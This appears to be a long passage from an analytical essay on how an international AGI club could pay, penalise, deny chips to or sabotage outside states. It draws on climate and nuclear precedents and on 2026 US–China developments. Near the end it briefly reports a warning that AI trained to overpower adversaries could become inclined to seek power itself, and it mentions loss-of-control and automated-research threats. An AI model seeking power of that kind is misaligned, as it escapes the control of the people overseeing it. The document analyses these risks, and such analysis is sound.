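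The club could pay non-members for conduct that inspectors can verify, such as handing over chips, opening data centres to inspection or cancelling training runs. A state would then earn nothing by sounding reckless. It might still build extra data centres to be paid for closing them, so the club should base payments on what each state had on a past date.

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether an AI system is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that changing a test's prompts can significantly change a model's results, and cites the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. For now, a club would have to pay outsiders to build less, since it couldn't tell whether they were building more safely. A careful outsider may then have to cut back more than the risks of its programme justify, and it will want compensation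 for that.

Paying in instalments addresses a different problem, which is that an outsider could take the money and leave. Suppose the payoffs in the example build up evenly over ten years, so that the outsider gets 0.3 a year inside the club and 0.5 outside. If the club pays the outsider 4.5 on the first day, the outsider gains 0.2 a year by leaving on the second. If the club instead pays 0.45 a year for as long as the outsider complies, the outsider gets 0.75 a year inside, compared with 0.5 outside, and has a good reason to stay.

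The outsider then has to trust the members. Once its engineers have found other jobs and its chips are out of date, it can no longer go back to 0.5 a year, and the members may be tempted to cut the instalments. It could ask for more money at the start, or for restraint that it could reverse if they stopped paying. Either would weaken the members' protection.

A club could also offer every state the same fixed terms, so that no state could get more by seeming more dangerous, but this can be expensive. If the club paid 4.5 to every state that promised not to build frontier AI, ten states with no programme would collect 45 in total for giving up nothing. The club could pay only states that already had a programme on a certain date, but that would reward those that had taken the most risks.

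Fixed terms also require the club to forgo some worthwhile deals. An outsider that could make a private gain of 9 by going alone, instead of 6, would want at least 5 to join. The members would gain from paying up to 7, but if they made an exception, every other outsider would ask for one too. Holding to 4.5 means accepting the risk from this state to keep payments to the others fixed. That may be sensible with many small outsiders, but it would make little sense with a state as large as China.

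### Terms that stop short of membership

The members could reduce the danger from an outsider without admitting it to the club, by rewarding it for stopping frontier training. Suppose these limited terms were worth 3 to the outsider, compared with 4 for full membership, and cost the members 1 instead of 3 because the members shared less. The outsider would then want at least 3 in payment. If the limited terms ended the risk just as well as full membership, the members would pay up to 9, and the surplus would be 6 instead of 5.

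Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", published in January 2026, proposes letting countries outside the founding group, including China, buy a stake and join later. The plan's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It is modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites.

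Countries that stayed out would be "in good standing" if they verifiably stopped training frontier models and didn't attack members. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ computing operations for a training run without the project's permission. Countries in good standing would get:

- cheap but restricted access to the project's models;
- the right to trade in AI-related and AI-generated products;
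- a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty;
- a share of the equity, and so of the profits.

The plan reserves 10 percent of the equity for these countries, half of it divided equally and half by population. If 100 countries qualified, a country with 1 percent of their combined population would get 0.1 percent of the equity, and one with 20 percent would get just over 1 percent. A country can't increase its share by looking dangerous. For the same reason, a state that could build AGI itself would get little extra, even though it would have much more to give up.

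The promise about sovereignty may matter more to such a state than the equity. Forethought would guard against an American takeover of the project by giving every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres, and by splitting the encrypted model weights among them if feasible. Countries in good standing would get neither safeguard and would have to rely on the founders to restrain each other.

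The founders would also control who was in good standing. That decision takes a two-thirds majority, and they would have just enough votes, since the United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent. An outsider might reasonably ask for an independent body to decide instead. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

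The MIRI team's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations to train. States that joined would have to stop training models of a size that was already ordinary when the draft appeared.

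In return, the coalition could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In its reply to critics of the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share the costs. The coalition would also fund jobs in safer research for former AI developers, making them more expensive for outside states to hire.

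These are modest rewards for such a large sacrifice, but Scher and colleagues mainly expect states to join because they come to understand the danger. Likewise, an outsider in the running example joins without payment if it expects a catastrophe to harm it badly enough. Access to supervised computers is unlikely to win over a government that doesn't believe in the danger.

A coalition that has halted its own work towards AGI is also less threatening to outsiders than one that is racing to build it. But an outsider that kept going would face no competition from the coalition, so it could gain more by going alone. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up with them within a couple of years. Paying smaller states to join would still be worthwhile after the two leaders had agreed to stop.

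### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is a similar bargain on a global scale. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. In return, they could get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. The terms are the same for every non-nuclear state, so none can get more under the treaty by seeming more dangerous.

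Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. North Korea, India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly has them. The treaty's standard terms did not attract or keep some of the states that most wanted a bomb, while many of those that signed would probably never have built one. Ukraine joined but received far more than the standard terms for doing so.

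Membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty wasn't always enough either. The MIRI team mentions that Iran's nuclear programme was repeatedly sabotaged even though Iran belonged to the treaty. The team still hopes that its proposed agreement would be adopted at least as widely. That may not be enough for AI if a single exception could cause a catastrophe.

The "NPT for AI" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would offer states access to advanced chips as its main benefit. A state could import them only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agency would also promote research and share benefits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Chips might be a better inducement than nuclear equipment because fewer companies make them. Between 6 and 59 companies make each of the goods that nuclear exporters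 jointly control, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

### When sharing adds to the danger

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Non-members could misuse benefits from an AGI club in the same way. Chips bought for hospitals can also train a dangerous model, and a model that helps design medicines might help someone design a pathogen.

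Different inducements carry different risks:

| Inducement | Can the club take it back? | Could it make the recipient more dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Money or debt relief | Only the part it hasn't yet paid | Yes, if the money pays for AI development |
| Trade in AI products | Yes | Slightly, by making the recipient richer |
| Restricted access to a model | Yes, but not what users have already learned or copied from its answers | Yes, through misuse or copying |
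| Time on supervised computers | Yes | Slightly, if the supervision works |
| Chips to keep | No | Yes, and probably the most |

Forethought's plan roughly follows this order: countries in good standing could use restricted models, but only full members could buy frontier chips. Forethought accepts that including more countries could make the project's secrets harder to keep, and calls for very strong security to stop non-members from stealing the model weights and using them to build more advanced systems unsafely.

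Small risks add up when a club shares its models widely. Suppose that giving a harmless state access creates a 0.1 percent risk that somebody there will misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. If fifty such states have access, the combined risk is about 4.9 percent, nearly as much as the outsider's 5 percent risk in the example. The club could therefore pay a large sum to buy out the outsider and then create almost as much risk by sharing too freely.

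This argument is strong against giving outsiders powerful general models, but much weaker against sharing what those models produce. A club could supply a new vaccine or better weather forecasts without handing over the system that made them. But these products are less likely than the models themselves to satisfy a government that wants to build its own AI, because they leave that government dependent on the club.

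### Restraint between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to agree on some limits without joining a common club or paying each other. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

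The channel could warn each government earlier of an accident in the other country. But Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

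Small agreements like this can be worthwhile because they require so little of the members. In the running example, a channel that reduced the outsider's risk from 5 to 4.5 percent would lower the members' expected loss by 1 unit, without their having to share any models or admit anyone. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

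Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He also said that competition between the two countries would not affect this (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

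If both countries keep to it, the agreement could make an accidental war less likely, but it does not address the risk of a laboratory losing control of a model during training. Going further would probably require inspections, and the American government is wary of anything resembling international control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said in September that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

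In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States also tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, but Bessent said China had ordered few as it tried to develop its own. Access to second-tier American chips may therefore no longer be much of an incentive. Better chips might interest China more, but they would also speed up the AI programme that worries the United States.

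## Coercing outsiders: trade penalties and denial of chips

A ban on chip sales can penalize a state for staying outside the club, in which case the state can end the ban by joining. It can also deny the state the chips it needs to build dangerous AI, whether or not it ever decides to join. These two purposes can conflict. If a government expects the ban to continue after it joins, the ban gives it no reason to join. But if the club lifts the ban for every new member, it may supply chips to one that later leaves.

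The American ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China is mainly meant to deny China the technology. It aims to preserve the American advantage over China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Washington has not offered to lift the ban in return for safety rules.

### Tariffs in a climate club

Nordhaus separates internal penalties from external ones. An internal penalty uses only the choices countries already face in the dispute. If one country breaks a climate treaty, the others can punish it by abandoning their own emissions cuts, but then they suffer from the extra emissions too. Likewise, an AI club that dropped its safety rules until an outsider joined would also endanger its own members. An external penalty uses some other relationship, usually trade. For example, states that want to protect whales can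 put a duty on related products from a country that won't cooperate.

In the club Nordhaus proposes, members charge a uniform percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. He tested it in a model of 15 countries and regions, with tariffs from zero to 10 percent and four carbon prices that members would have to adopt.

| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if every region joined | What happens |
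|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Every region joins at a tariff of 2 percent or more |
| $25 | 18% | Every region joins at a tariff of 2 percent or more |
| $50 | 36% | At 2 percent, about three regions belong at any time and membership keeps changing; at 5 percent or more, the club achieves over 90 percent of the possible gain |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10 percent |

Without a tariff, no region joins at any of these prices. If the other rich countries had joined a $25 club without tariffs, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off staying out. A 4 percent tariff would instead make it $44.1 billion a year better off joining. Much of that gain comes from the tariffs it would charge countries still outside, so the gain would shrink as they joined.

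Few countries join the club at a target carbon price of $100 because the cost of joining rises much faster than the price. Compared with a $25 target, a country has to cut emissions four times as deeply, and the average tonne costs four times as much to avoid, so the total cost is about sixteen times as high. The harm from the tariff stays the same, so most countries would rather pay it, and few countries charge it because few have joined. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price is lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target.

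These tariff rates don't carry over to AI. Nordhaus assumes that every tonne of carbon does the same damage, and he notes that a threshold for catastrophe would raise different issues. The risk from states outside an AI club probably has such a threshold. But the reason the climate club fails at a carbon price of $100 a tonne applies to any penalty that stays fixed while the reward for refusing to cooperate grows.

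### When the prize outgrows the penalty

In the running example, the outsider gets 3 units inside the club and 5 outside, so any penalty above 2 makes joining the better choice. If the outsider's private gain from going alone were 12 instead of 6, the outsider would get 11 outside, and the club would need a penalty above 8. Each extra unit of private gain raises the required penalty by one unit.

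A penalty usually hurts members too. Suppose they lose half as much as the outsider does while it refuses to join. They gain 7 if it joins. The last column of the table gives the lowest chance of success at which the threat is worth making.

| Outsider's private gain | Penalty needed | Members' cost if it refuses | Chance of success members need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 13% |
| 9 | 5 | 2.5 | 26% |
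| 12 | 8 | 4 | 36% |
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 53% |

As AI approaches AGI, the private gain from building AGI may rise quickly. The value of ordinary trade with the club probably won't rise as fast, so a tariff that would have persuaded a state in one year may be too small a few years later. Trade in AI products may be an exception, because its value would rise along with the gain from building AGI.

A larger club can also impose a larger penalty. If members accounting for all of the outsider's foreign trade could impose a penalty of 8, members accounting for half of it could impose only about 4. That would be enough for an outsider with a private gain of up to 8, but not for one with a gain of 12. The penalty a club can impose is therefore smallest when the club is new and most needs members.

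Penalties have some advantages over payments. A threat that works costs the members nothing, and an outsider can't earn more by looking more dangerous. Penalties also work on governments that don't believe in the danger. An outsider that puts the risk at zero will still join, but the penalty has to be 3 instead of 2.

Nordhaus has another reason to leave payments out of his club. Suppose three countries can divide a surplus of 300 by majority vote. If they agree to take 100 each, two of them can abandon that deal and take 110 each, leaving 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and so on without end. A fixed tariff rate gives them less to bargain over.

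But a penalty can also force through a bad agreement. When the outsider's private gain is 12, it needs a payment of 8 to join, and the members would pay no more than 7, so voluntary bargaining fails. A penalty of 8 could still make the outsider join, but the members would gain 7 and the outsider would lose 8, for a combined loss of 1. Coercion would be easier to defend if much of the private gain came from dominating other countries, since those countries would benefit from the outsider's loss.

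### Certificates and the ozone treaty

Most proposals for AI would restrict trade in AI products instead of taxing all imports. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify states, not companies, by checking whether they had written the common standards into law and could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies, which should make it harder for rival governments to learn trade secrets through inspections. The standards might require licences for training runs above 10²⁴ operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

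Participating states would refuse products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state, and could stop selling chips to that state. Civil aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, but it cannot ground a plane. The American regulator can ban a country's airlines if the country's oversight falls short, and China and the European Union have related policies. A government that wants its airlines to reach those markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

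Punishing a rule-breaker is usually a public good, and each state would like the others to bear the cost. The proposal by Trager and colleagues could avoid this problem by making each state's certification depend on enforcing the restrictions. Enforcement would then continue by default, and stopping it would take political effort. But if a very large market left, others might follow, and the arrangement could weaken or collapse.

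A more serious gap for outside risk is that the scheme covers only civilian AI, so a state could keep its certificate while its military ran a reckless programme. Restricting AI products may also put too little pressure on some states. Nordhaus rejects tariffs based on the carbon in each import partly because they miss most emissions. The United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a duty on the carbon in its exports would barely affect its coal plants. A ban on AI products would likewise do little to a programme that served the outsider's own army and offices, unless AI had become part of nearly everything the country sold.

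The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent. Its members agreed to stop buying the chemicals from non-members and later to stop selling to them. They also banned imports of certain products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and aerosol cans. A non-member could be exempted if the members determined at a meeting that it was complying with the treaty's limits. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified the treaty.

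A similar exemption would let a careful outsider keep its trade without joining. Customs checks have limits, though. The ozone treaty's members considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, and concluded in 1993 that this wasn't practical. Customs officers would have the same trouble identifying a machine part designed by an uncertified state's AI, because it would look like any other part.

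The treaty succeeded partly because of its trade rules, but also because a fund helped developing countries pay for the change and industry found substitutes at a reasonable cost. The private gain from staying out was also small, since no government expected refrigerants to make it the world's leading power. For advanced AI, that gain may be enormous.

### How denial is supposed to work

If the gains from advanced AI are too large for trade penalties to deter outsiders, members can still try to deny them the chips needed to build it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an international halt could work without every state joining, as long as the United States and China both did. Computing power is easier to control than ideas or software. *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes researchers who call it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

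The supply chain for AI chips depends on a few companies. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all of them in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the smallest features. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. If the governments that host these companies acted together, they could cut off an outsider's supply, and the chips it already had would gradually break down or fall out of date.

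The MIRI team would add two restrictions that don't depend on chips. Members would refuse to import AI services from outsiders, so reckless developers would earn less and couldn't undercut firms that obey the rules. Researchers who moved abroad to evade the ban on helping outside research would risk arrest.

The ageing of outsiders' chips helps the club less than it may seem to, because an old chip performs as many operations as it did when new, as long as it still works. A chip that is too slow to compete commercially may still be good enough for building AI that reaches a fixed level of danger.

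Better algorithms also work against the club. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an outsider with only 1/27 of the computing needed for a dangerous training run would have enough in three years, even if it never got another chip.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Share of the outsider's chips that break each year | Time until it can do the training run |
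|---|---|---|
| Threefold | None | 3 years |
| Threefold | One third | 4.8 years |
| Threefold | Half | 8.1 years |
| 1.5-fold | One third | Never |

The breakage rates are invented, but the comparison shows why Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to restrict research as well as chips. Denying chips only delays outsiders if algorithms keep improving at the usual pace, but it could hold them back indefinitely if that pace halves. The MIRI team thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance this research, which makes a ban conceivable. But a club can't bind researchers who are already outside it, and a single discovery can greatly reduce the computing needed. The team cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it about sevenfold.

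### What export controls have achieved

The MIRI team's plan assumes that China is a member. Current export controls are a harder test of chip denial because the United States and some of its partners are trying to keep chips from China, the country best able to produce substitutes.

The controls have leaked badly. Early in 2025 the American Commerce Department said it would stop enforcing a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales and replace it, but it didn't replace it until 16 November 2026. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Chinese companies could rent the chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, so the chips didn't have to enter China.

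The new rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, although American companies running data centres there are exempt. Overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese firms must identify their end users, and have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions.

President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reports. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the company says it has obeyed the law. A club with many members would have more governments that might hesitate like this, and one government's reluctance can undo everyone else's restrictions. Existing export control groups, which cover goods such as missile parts and chemicals, try to prevent this with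 what Trager and colleagues describe as a "no undercut" policy, under which members don't sell what another member has refused to sell.

Chip controls can still have an effect when some firms get around them. Chinese firms would have had less reason to rent chips in Malaysia if they could have got enough good ones at home, and news from China's chipmakers also suggests a shortage. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next AI chip by three quarters but admits that supply can't keep up with demand. *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (CNews, 2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers raised prices for new AI chips by up to 50 percent in two months as memory became more expensive. The MIRI team lists memory among the bottlenecks.

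China is becoming less dependent on American chips. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) attributes Nvidia's retreat from the country to geopolitics and China's pursuit of self-reliance. Analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90 percent of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The United States would then have little left to withhold except the equipment and memory that Chinese chipmakers still need. China could still be short of chips, however, because the domestic share also rises when imports fall.

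The controls have also not given the United States a long lead in models. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A year later, commentators disagreed about whether the gap was months or weeks. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but a lead of months gives members very little time to prepare for a failure outside the club.

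Many Chinese models are open-weight, which limits what any chip ban can do, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. An import ban can stop a foreign company from selling its model as a service, but it can't recall weights people have already downloaded. Denying chips therefore works best against future training and does little about misuse of models already in circulation.

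### Slower, but perhaps less careful

Denying chips to an outsider could slow it down but also make it less careful. In the running example, the 5 percent risk might combine a 50 percent chance that the outsider builds dangerous AI with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. Suppose a chip ban cuts the chance that it builds dangerous AI to 30 percent. If the chance of catastrophe given dangerous AI stays at 10 percent, the total risk falls to 3 percent and the members' expected loss falls from 10 to 6. But if the ban also makes the outsider reckless and doubles that chance to 20 percent, the total risk rises to 6 percent and the expected loss to 12. In this example, the ban helps only if the chance of catastrophe given dangerous AI stays below about 17 percent.

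The MIRI team recognises this danger, and warns that a state might "dash for the finish line" if it believed it could reach superintelligence before others could stop it. Members that found out might then join the race. A state whose chips are wearing out could be more tempted to dash, because it has to use them soon or lose the chance.

Denying chips to an outsider could also make it more careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing speeds up development and so leaves researchers less time to learn from each generation of systems. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that has to wait for chips has longer to study what it has already built, though its government may not let it use the time that way.

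Coercion could also make outsiders more secretive. An outsider that expects members to cut off its suppliers has good reason to hide who they are, how many chips it has and where it keeps them. Members would then find it harder to judge the risk or to notice a dash in time. Chinese developers have so far kept publishing many of their models despite the controls, which is some evidence against a general retreat into secrecy. But members can't tell from a published model what its developer is training next or how carefully.

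Whether a chip ban makes an outsider more careful or more secretive probably depends on whether it thinks it can get the ban lifted. A state that could end the ban by accepting inspections has a reason to slow down and open up. If the ban is permanent, the same state has more reason to hide its work and build its own chip supply. A club that mainly wants outsiders to take more care should therefore set conditions for lifting the ban, even though outsiders that meet them would then get chips.

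### Who can coerce whom

The MIRI team expects economic pressure to work because most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. That is a good argument for a club that includes both powers, but it doesn't explain how a club led by one could coerce the other.

China responded to the November rule within a day. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Nordhaus's model assumes that non-members never retaliate, and he would amend international trade law to forbid retaliation.

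Retaliation makes a threat much harder to justify. If the outsider's private gain is 12 and the members would lose 4 by imposing the penalty, they need a 36 percent chance of success. If they would lose another 5 from the outsider's countermeasures, they need a 56 percent chance. A great power can do more damage in return than a small state, and it usually has more to gain from its own AI programme.

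Small states are easier to coerce, but most of them can't build frontier AI. Even a weak state can hold out if it wants something badly enough. The MIRI team cites the crippling sanctions on North Korea as an example of how the world can respond to a state that defies it, but North Korea still has its nuclear weapons.

The outsider could also be the United States. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea host most of the critical manufacturers, so in principle they could cut off its supply of new chips. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and the United States is currently the one applying pressure. Bills in the American Senate would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on the equipment that Chinese chipmakers can buy.

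### What penalties cost the club

Most sanctions hurt the countries that impose them. Nordhaus gives the example of European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which would probably raise energy prices for Europeans. He prefers a small tariff because it can leave the importing country better off. Foreign sellers often absorb part of the tariff by lowering their prices, and the importing government keeps the revenue. The benefit disappears if the tariff is too high or the other side responds with its own.

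A chip ban lacks that advantage, because the seller loses the sale and the government collects nothing. A ban can also speed up a competitor's growth. Nvidia was a leading advocate of selling chips to China. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, said the revelations about Nvidia and Megaspeed had cast doubt on the argument for such sales.

The cost would also fall unevenly, because members with chip industries would lose sales while the others would get the same protection at almost no cost. In the running example, the members gain 7 in total if the outsider joins, so the members without chip industries could compensate those that lose sales. If they refused, the few countries able to enforce a ban would have the strongest reason to relax it.

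Chip controls also burden countries they don't target. Buyers in Brazil and Indonesia now need American licences because their neighbours or their own companies might pass chips on to China. If a club hopes to recruit such countries later, its penalties may make a rival club more attractive to them.

Nordhaus warns that tying climate policy to trade could endanger an open trading system that took decades to negotiate and has greatly raised living standards. He would accept that risk only if the benefits were clear, and he wants his amendments to trade law to stress that climate change is an exceptionally grave threat, so that governments don't use trade penalties for every worthy cause. An AI club would have to make a similar case while its members disagreed about the size of the danger. Safety penalties would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary protection for members' AI companies,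 especially if the rules exempted those companies, as the November rule exempts American data centres in the five listed countries.

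## Suppressing outside programmes by sabotage or force

If an outsider refuses payment and can tolerate penalties, the members of an AGI club might consider suppression, which means stopping or delaying its AI programme against its will. They could corrupt its training runs, seize chips being shipped to it or bomb its data centres.

Members gain from this only if the damage they avert exceeds the cost of acting plus the retaliation they should expect. Let r again be the probability that the outsider causes a catastrophe, and D the damage to members if it does. Suppose an attack would remove a share s of the risk and cost K to carry out, with a probability v of provoking retaliation that costs members R. They gain by attacking if

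srD > K + vR

In the running example, D is 200. Suppose an attack halves the risk, causes members a direct loss of 1, and carries a 10 percent chance of retaliation that causes a further loss of 60. The expected loss from attacking is 1 + 6 = 7. At a 5 percent risk, the attack averts an expected loss of only 5, leaving members 2 worse off. At a 10 percent risk, it averts 10, leaving them 3 better off. They break even at 7 percent.

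Members could instead pay the outsider to join. The table gives members' total expected cost, including any remaining risk. The last column assumes an even split of the surplus, so members pay the outsider 4.5 or 9 and also bear the admission cost of 3.

| Risk from the outsider | Do nothing | Attack | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 20 | 17 | 12 |

Paying the outsider to join is the cheapest option for members in both cases, but the possibility of an attack can lower the payment. Suppose that at a 10 percent risk, an attack would also cut the outsider's private gain from 6 to 3. Allowing for the remaining risk to itself, the outsider would get 2 outside the club and 3 inside, so it would pay up to 1 unit to join. Members would pay at most 14, because above that an attack would be cheaper. An even split of the gains from a deal now gives a payment of 6.5 instead of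 9. At a 5 percent risk, members would lose by attacking, and an outsider that knows this can ignore the threat.

### Why members might attack anyway

Two sides that would both gain from a deal can still fight, because members may not believe the outsider's promise to stop. At a 10 percent risk, members lose 12 with the deal and 17 with the attack. If the outsider might take the money and carry on in secret, members have to add 20 times the chance of that to their loss from the deal. Once they put the chance above 25 percent, attacking looks like the smaller loss.

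The outsider also doubts the club's promises, because a club with a large enough lead could later break them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could require its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a new AI without that rule, but thinks the country may be reluctant to constrain itself so tightly.

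A shift in power can also lead to an attack. Suppose the outsider is moving its chips into bunkers, and in a year members will no longer be able to reach them. It could then demand 17, the most that members would give at a 10 percent risk, which would leave them no better off than with no deal. Members that expect this would rather attack now and gain 3. A promise by the outsider never to ask for more than 9 would prevent the attack if someone could enforce it later, but nobody could.

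The two sides may also misjudge each other. Suppose the outsider thinks members put the risk at 20 percent, so it asks for 20 units. Members put it at 10 percent and would pay no more than 14. If the outsider mistakes their refusal for a bluff, the talks collapse and members attack, although any payment up to 14 would have left both sides better off than an attack.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

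In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it controlled the superintelligence and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They expect states to threaten each other's projects with escalating attacks, from covert sabotage up through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that a nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM would strike before its rival's project succeeded.

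They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that a rival could not easily tell when this had begun. AI speeds up research a little more with each model, so a developer can approach full automation without any single step that would clearly justify an attack. With Anthropic's cooperation, METR had more information than a foreign intelligence agency would have, but it could say only that the company's July models might have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

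Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no one seems willing to test that threshold. They add that most projections put months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than slow a project down. Developers who discover sabotage in a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have hit. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress.

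*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises an even more basic objection. A state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed by sabotage, so it may as well keep going. The running example supports this. At a 10 percent risk, an outsider that continues its programme through an attack gets 2, while one that gives up its programme and receives nothing in return gets 0. Joining the club gives it 3, so the threat works only when combined with an offer of membership.

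Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even if they don't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would show others what it intended. They add that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone proposes MAIM, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make this less chaotic. That is a fair reply to critics who blame MAIM for dangers that any race would bring, but it doesn't show that the threats would hold anyone back for long.

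Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it would then attack or sabotage American projects, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that this sequence slows AI by six months or more. The figures are one writer's judgement, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is fairly likely.

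Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence of this kind deserves further study because it could buy time, but they expect it to be temporary. They also warn that a state in such a stand-off would want AI systems that are good at overpowering its adversaries, and that training for this could make the systems more inclined to seek power themselves.

Some analysts would rather not rely on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets to AGI first. Resilience may help against an aggressor, but it helps less if an outsider loses control of its own system.

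### Protective actions and wartime coalitions

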